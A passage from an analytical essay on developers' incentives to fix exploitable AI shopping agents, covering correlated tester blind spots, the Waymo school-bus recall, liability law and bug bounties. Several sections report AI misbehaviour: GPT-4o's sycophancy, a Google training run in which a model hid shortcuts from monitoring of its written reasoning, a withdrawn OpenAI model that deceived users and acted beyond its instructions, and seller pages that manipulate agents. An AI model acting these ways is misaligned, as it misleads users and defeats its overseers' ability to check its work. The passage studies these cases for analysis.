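Another copy of the same model is a convenient tester for a shopping agent, but it may overlook the pages that fool the agent. Anthropic noticed a similar problem in its office shop, where the shopkeeper and its manager ran on the same model.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains the problem with a formula from research on software reliability. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the builder's product has a flaw in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the tester misses it. If builder and tester fail independently within each situation, the probability that a flaw occurs and escapes notice is

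E[*b*(*x*)·*t*(*x*)] = E[*b*]·E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E is the average over all situations. Multiplying the two average rates gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. If both find the same situations difficult, the covariance is positive and more flaws escape.

Suppose a tenth of all product pages are hard for the model. On each of these, the agent has a 55 percent chance of being exploitable and the tester has a 55 percent chance of missing the flaw. On all other pages both chances are 5 percent. Each averages 10 percent, so the developer might expect undetected flaws on 1 percent of pages. The actual figure is

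0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 percent.

A tester that missed 10 percent of flaws on every kind of page would leave only 1 percent, even though its average miss rate is no better.

A developer can measure this overlap by planting flaws unrelated to its own model. Ghanem divides the tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on the planted ones, which would give a ratio of 1 if the failures were independent. In the example, the tester misses 32.5 percent of the agent's flaws and 10 percent of the planted ones, a ratio of 3.25.

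People have shared blind spots too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that build, defend and test a system all fail together, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

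Using a tester model from another company solves only part of the problem, because that model may have learned from much of the same text. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement are more independent, at least for the faults they cover. For example, the linear program that Andrews and Sarkar used will find a Dutch book if one exists, even when a language model rates the probabilities as reasonable.

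Sharing a model can even help a tester predict what the agent will do. The attackers in the Go experiments used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, but the rules of Go determined who won. A tester can likewise use a copy of the shopping agent to predict what it will buy, as long as something else, such as a price comparison, determines whether the purchase was bad.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

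Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns its cars and can update them centrally. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes how the new method interfered with an older feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses. When some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, their software calculated that they were in the bus's way, and they drove on while its red lights were flashing. Nobody was exploiting the cars, and the fault was a regression, since the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

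Engineers identified the cause in October. They changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way, and the change reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

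Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January. Two or three of the 24 came after a four-hour session in early December in which Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses. The rate fell from about one violation every five days to one every 12, but school holidays probably account for part of the decrease.

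At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January. It sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Because the car had stopped and waited for an answer, replaying the original fault might not have revealed this one. To catch it, Waymo would have had to test the whole service, including the assistants, and count every bus that a car passed, whatever the cause.

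In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Most incidents in Austin's count happened before then, and the regulator keeps its total confidential, so it is hard to say how much the update helped. The inquiry is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

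### When a general fix pays for itself

If narrow patches keep failing, the developer can look for a general fix. Doing so usually takes more work at the start, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of the agent's weaknesses anyone would ever find.

Suppose an agent has 200 weaknesses, and each one that exploiters find costs $250,000 in losses and repairs. A general fix costs $10 million and removes 80 percent of the weaknesses. If exploiters would eventually find all 200, the fix prevents 160 incidents and saves $40 million. If they would find only ten, it prevents eight incidents and saves $2 million, so narrow patches are cheaper.

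Let *m* be the number of weaknesses that exploiters would find, *c* the cost of each one they find, *a* the fraction that the general fix removes, and *G* the cost of the fix, including any regressions. The fix pays for itself if

*m* > *G* / (*a·c*).

In the example, the break-even point is 50 weaknesses, or a quarter of the total.

Fast central patching raises the number of weaknesses at which the general fix breaks even. If the developer detects and patches exploits so quickly that each one costs only $50,000, that number rises to 250, which is more than the agent has. Being able to patch every copy at once can therefore remove the financial reason for the general fix. Cheaper searches with AI strengthen that reason, because exploiters find more of the weaknesses.

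The developer can't observe *m* in advance, but it can use two testers to estimate how many weaknesses there are. Suppose one tester finds 40, another finds 30, and six are on both lists. The second tester has found 15 percent of the first one's list, so if the 30 it found are also 15 percent of all weaknesses, there are 200. This assumes that the testers search independently. If they share a model, they might find 20 of the same weaknesses, and the estimate would drop to 60. A developer that expects exploiters to find a third of the weaknesses would then plan for 20 incidents instead of 67, and would reject a general fix that was worth buying.

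How long the fix lasts also matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, in which removing a dangerous ability protects against attackers of any skill, while detection has to keep improving as the attackers do. For a shopping agent, a hard limit on what it can pay should outlast a filter for suspicious phrases. A fix that carries over to later versions prevents incidents in those versions too, so *m* should include them.

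Exploitation will push a developer to make its agent coherent only if incoherence causes enough of the costly weaknesses. Suppose 20 of the 200 weaknesses come from circular preferences or inconsistent probabilities, and the other 180 from how the agent reads product pages. Training that made the agent perfectly coherent would save at most $5 million, so spending $10 million on it would lose money even if exploiters found every weakness. Better training in reading product pages could save up to $45 million without changing the agent's preferences.

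For an agent that placed bets, however, general training in coherence could take less work than repeated patching. A bettor could use a linear program to search for Dutch books automatically, and correcting one probability at a time might create new inconsistencies with the others. The developer could instead run the same program before each bet and refuse any bet that would complete a guaranteed loss. If that check took less work than the training, the agent's probabilities could stay as inconsistent as before.

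## Find out what the developer is rewarded for fixing

A developer can know how to repair its agent and still gain nothing by doing so. In the earlier patching example, a developer that bore one percent of its customers' losses let them lose $73 million a year rather than pay $1.5 million for a repair. To predict how a developer will respond to an exploit, we therefore need to know who pays for the losses and what the developer measures when it chooses between versions.

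### Who paid for cash machine fraud

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

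Anderson's general rule is to expect problems wherever the party that could protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. He cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals using that computer to attack Amazon.

Nearly 25 years later, in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) still blame the poor quality of commercial software largely on misaligned incentives. They consider the most critical misalignment to be that consumers bear most of the harm from software problems and developers bear little.

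Shopping agents make this worse, because the British bank customer at least knew that money was missing.

### Where a one percent share comes from

The developer's share of the losses can be tiny even if the company never refuses a refund. Leaving aside lost subscriptions and fines, the share is

*s* = *n·c·f*,

where *n* is the fraction of losses that customers notice, *c* the fraction of noticed losses for which they claim, and *f* the fraction of claimed money that the developer pays back. If customers notice 2 percent of the losses, claim for half of those and always get their money, the share is one percent.

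In the million-copy example, the patch becomes profitable for the developer when the share reaches about 2.1 percent. The developer would release the patch if customers noticed just over 4 percent of their losses instead of 2 percent.

The developer controls much of what customers notice, because it designs the receipts and decides whether they show what other shops charged. It also has a reason not to search too hard for exploits. Suppose it discovers that the headphone seller took $2 million in ten days. Refunds cost it $20,000 if it keeps quiet, but $1 million if it tells every customer and half of them claim.

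Contracts determine much of *f*. According to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*, American courts have let software companies contract away responsibility for defects since roughly the mid-1990s. The lawyer Douglas Phillips calls the standard software licence a "legislative license", because each licence has in effect become its own governing law.

Large customers face such terms too. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million. A lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued for gross negligence and on other grounds, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead.

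### Selling first and fixing later

Incentives also affect how many flaws an agent has at release. Anderson describes a philosophy that people attributed to Microsoft, "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers it perfectly rational in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because the first company to attract many users may keep the whole market.

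Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) argue in *Sell First, Fix Later* that a company with a large market has more reason to release a product early, with more bugs, and repair it afterwards, because a patch costs about the same to develop however many copies it repairs. In their model, market size has no such effect for physical goods, where every repair costs money. The same reasoning applies to fleets of AI agents, so cheap central patching can increase the number of flaws that reach customers.

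Early release isn't necessarily bad for customers. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Suppose, as an invented example, that five more days of testing would reveal the headphone exploit before release. Without the tests, each copy loses 20 cents a day for ten days, or $2. But skipping them gives each copy five more days of use. Each day earns the developer 30 cents and gives the customer another 50 cents' worth of convenience, so the extra days are worth $4 and releasing the agent early is better on balance.

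The developer reaches the same decision for a different reason. It compares $1.50 of extra income with its one percent share of the $2 loss, which is 2 cents. If the exploit cost each customer $100, its share would be $1, and it would still release early. Releasing early is right when the loss is $2 and badly wrong when it is $100, but the developer does it in both cases because it bears only one percent of the loss.

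A company that hosts its own agent bears more of the cost when something breaks, but that doesn't necessarily lead it to patch more thoroughly. In the model in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), a hosting company does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them than a company whose customers run the software themselves. The hosting company also makes more profit. Hosted software isn't necessarily worse for society, because the number of defects that remain may still be lower than the socially efficient number. But making a developer bear more of the cost can have surprising effects once it adjusts its release date as well as its patches.

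### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a developer that wants to serve its customers has to rely on measurements, and these can make the wrong version look better. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of such a mistake after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

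OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained such updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

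Training can produce a model that flatters users even if nobody wants one. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while users' ratings score them 0.60 and 0.75. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if the two signals are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.70.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable. OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a small trial comparing the two versions (an A/B test), people who tried the new one seemed to like it.

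The warnings came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for it. The company chose good numbers over the testers' subjective impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

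The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). OpenAI admitted in that post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

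OpenAI then promised to change how it releases updates:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release. Before, the company had mostly used its tests for deception and made-up facts to track progress.
- Testers' impressions can block a release even when the A/B test looks good.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
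- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference.

Public embarrassment over GPT-4o led OpenAI to change its update process. OpenAI restored the old version, which removed one bad update, and introduced new rules meant to apply to every later one. The embarrassment did not come from a coherence problem or even an exploit, since nobody had exploited GPT-4o for money.

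The developer of a shopping agent could easily make the same mistake. Customers can rate the delivery time and the agent's friendliness, but few know what the headphones should have cost. If the developer rewards high ratings, the developer may favour a version that overpays and sounds confident about it.

### When customers want the old model back

Users can also push a developer to undo a change. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 percent of the time in a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent. Many users found the new model cold and demanded the old one. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again. The company also made GPT-5 warmer and kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

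Many of these users had grown attached to GPT-4o's style or had built habits around it, so their complaints don't show that they wanted flattery. They weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. But their reasons hardly matter to the company, because users who lose something they like complain at once and may cancel, while users misled by a model's flattery may never find out.

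In the patching condition, complaints of this kind raise *r*, and the return of GPT-4o suggests that a developer can feel the full effect of a regression. A patched shopping agent that asks for confirmation before each unusual purchase might both save its customers money and annoy them every week, but its ratings would reflect only the annoyance.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Measuring the right behaviour doesn't help if training makes the behaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of trouble. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of completing a task without doing it properly, but the penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as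 well.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer that tracked only the first number would have seen this as a success. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose the shopping agent's developer looks for exploits by searching the agents' reasoning for remarks such as "this description makes the higher price seem fair". The search misses about one case in nine if the agent leaves out 11.2 percent of such remarks, and more than one in three if it leaves out 36.4 percent. Penalising the remarks could therefore lower the developer's count of exploits while customers go on overpaying. It would also lengthen the exposure window of the next exploit, because the developer would have lost one of its best ways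 to detect it.

The result comes from one training run and concerns the model's own shortcuts, so penalising remarks about sellers might have a different effect. Still, the precaution takes little effort. The developer can reward the agent for paying a fair price, which the developer can check against other shops, and leave the agent's reasoning out of the reward so that it remains useful as evidence.

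### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

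OpenAI gave up something valuable when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help. The loss was smaller because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models just a week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

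In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that had good test scores despite its testers' doubts. In 2026, it stopped a release because of how the model behaved, as the rules it announced after the GPT-4o episode would require. The rules may not fully explain the decision, since a company also has reason to fear the publicity if a deceptive agent causes an accident.

Another reason Jain gave is that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as for users. A developer that uses its own agents for research and programming directly bears a large share of the losses if they deceive people or exceed their instructions, but it loses almost nothing if its customers' agents overpay for headphones. We should therefore expect developers to be stricter about faults that also hurt them, even if other faults harm customers more in total.

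### Paying people to report exploits

Some developers pay outsiders bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw privately instead of using it. Google opened a bounty programme specifically for its AI products in October 2025. Its standard reward is up to $20,000 for the most serious category, "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an AI product to change a victim's account or data. The programme excludes complaints that are only about the content a model generates, which go through other channels.

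A developer's share of the losses limits what it will pay for a report. If a report ends the headphone exploit ten days sooner, it saves customers $2 million, but a developer that bears one percent of the losses saves only $20,000. That sum could tempt an honest researcher, but it wouldn't tempt the seller, who can make $2 million from the phrase. A competing seller might report the phrase for free to win back customers.

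Bounties are also an uncertain way to find the particular flaw that an attacker knows. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours of testing finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson puts this chance at 10 percent, but his own inputs imply 1 percent.)

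A report is worth more to the developer if it leads to a general fix. In Anderson's example, half the dangerous bugs are the same type, and a new compiler (the program that turns code into working software) might remove them all.

### Making the developer liable

The most direct way to raise the developer's share is to make the developer compensate customers. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses an economic model to compare this policy with two alternatives: making the vendor pay customers' patching costs and setting a minimum security standard.

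Holding vendors liable for losses worked poorly in many cases. It could improve both security and social welfare in the long run only when attackers were unlikely to strike before a patch existed. August's summary of the work, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that a liable vendor tends to raise its price to reduce the number of users and therefore the compensation it owes. People who no longer buy the product lose its benefits, even if it becomes safer.

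Exploits of shopping agents mostly fall into the unfavourable category, because the headphone seller collects money before the developer knows about the phrase. But the model covers networks where customers install their own patches and those who don't endanger the others. Neither is true of a hosted fleet, so the model's warning only partly applies. A fully liable developer might still charge more, or stop its agents from buying at small, unfamiliar shops.

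Paying for patching makes more sense for business customers who have pinned an old version of the agent, because moving to the new one takes them time. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006), an earlier paper by August and Tunca, found that a rebate for customers who patch works best when both the risk and the cost of patching are high. Both the vendor and society did better with the rebate than with compulsory patching or a tax on use. The developer of a commercial agent could give a discount to businesses that move to the patched version within a week.

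Minimum standards worked best in the 2011 model when attacks before a patch were unlikely. Lam (2015) shows that when both the company and its customers can take precautions, holding the company to a well-chosen standard and making it liable for part of the damage can lead to the best outcome. Full compensation would give customers less reason to take precautions, such as setting a spending limit for their agent.

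Anderson warns against letting vendors choose and pay the evaluator who checks whether their product meets the standard, because they then shop around for whoever asks the fewest questions. A government that requires audits of AI agents could face the same problem.

### What current and proposed laws would cover

Lawmakers have begun to move some losses back to software companies, though mostly not the losses that exploited shopping agents cause.

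| Measure | Status | Main duty | Does it cover a small overpayment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Report flaws that attackers are using | Doubtful |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people for harm from defective products, including software | No |
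| US vehicle recall law | In force | Repair safety defects free of charge | No |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in December 2026 | Pay for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Probably not |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Informing users could do the most to raise *n*, because some customers would otherwise never notice a loss. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

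It is unclear whether the Act would apply to the headphone seller's case. It covers products with digital elements and the remote processing they need to work, so it may cover a shopping app but not an agent that customers use only through a website. It also defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The headphone seller changed only its own product page, and a lawyer could argue that the agent took every action after that.

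The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even if the customer only uses it over the internet. A manufacturer that controls updates, as a developer does under central patching, remains responsible after the sale. It can be liable for a defect that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. Releasing an improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer doesn't become liable merely by patching. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

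However, the directive excludes purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A customer who falls ill because an exploited agent ordered the wrong medicine may have a claim. If an exploit makes a million agents overpay by a dollar each, nobody has a claim under the directive, although consumer or contract law may still help.

Recall powers don't depend on the developer's share, because a regulator can insist on a repair that the company would not choose to make. Waymo's school-bus recall shows how quickly a central update can follow and why the regulator may need to check that it worked. For a hosted agent, a recall could mean restoring an older version or switching the agent off. But the American recall law for vehicles requires a risk to safety, and a law with the same requirement for agents wouldn't cover a loss of 20 cents on headphones.

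Interest in US federal legislation to make developers liable for flawed code had revived by the time of the CrowdStrike outage, as Musser (2025) notes in the New York University Law Review. The draft SAFE AI Act would partly do this. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Its liability clause concerns harm to third parties, such as a company that an agent breaks into while carrying out a task. A customer whose own agent overpays is not obviously a third party. The clause could therefore give developers a strong reason to prevent their agents from harming third parties, but much less reason to protect customers whose agents are exploited.

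### Do competition and reputation already make developers care?

One could argue that developers don't need any of this, because customers will leave a company whose agent keeps losing their money. The GPT-4o rollback supports this argument, since OpenAI began restoring the old version four days after it started releasing the new one, without waiting for a regulator or a court. Software companies faced similar pressure from worms. Tunca told Government Technology that vendors lose sales when worms spread because users blame them, even though many of those users haven't installed the available patches.

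The risk of losing even a small share of customers can make patching worthwhile for the developer. In the million-copy example, the developer with a one percent share saves 73 cents per copy by patching and spends $1.50, so it loses 77 cents per copy. Suppose each customer who leaves costs it $100 in future profit. Patching then pays if it keeps about one customer in 130 from leaving. A newspaper article about overpriced headphones could easily drive away that many.

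The same calculation gives a different answer if the exploit stays secret, because customers don't leave over a loss they don't know about. Anderson explains such markets with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose half of all used cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price drops to $1,000. A developer that spends $3 a month per customer on resisting exploits has the same problem as the owner of a good car, because customers won't pay the extra $3 if they can't tell that its agent gets better prices.

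Customers may stay even after they find out, because an agent that has learned their sizes, addresses and favourite brands is inconvenient to replace. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a company's customer base should equal what it would cost those customers to switch to a competitor. Customers may therefore tolerate more small losses the longer an agent has served them.

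Competition can also encourage speed more than care. When Arora and colleagues added a second company to their model, the company whose product offered customers more value released it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would. It also invested more in patching, which supports the reply. But the model assumes that customers value after-sale support, and they can do so only if they have some idea of what needs fixing.

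Reputation therefore works well against faults that people can see, such as a chatbot that flatters everyone, but poorly against the fruit trader's three-cent losses. Making those losses visible could help more than another law. A consumer organisation could have each company's agent buy the same thousand products every month and publish what each agent paid. The totals would show a consistent one percent difference that no customer could see on a receipt. Developers would compete on the result, and some would no doubt train their agents to recognise the test, so the organisation would have to shop through ordinary accounts and keep its product list secret.
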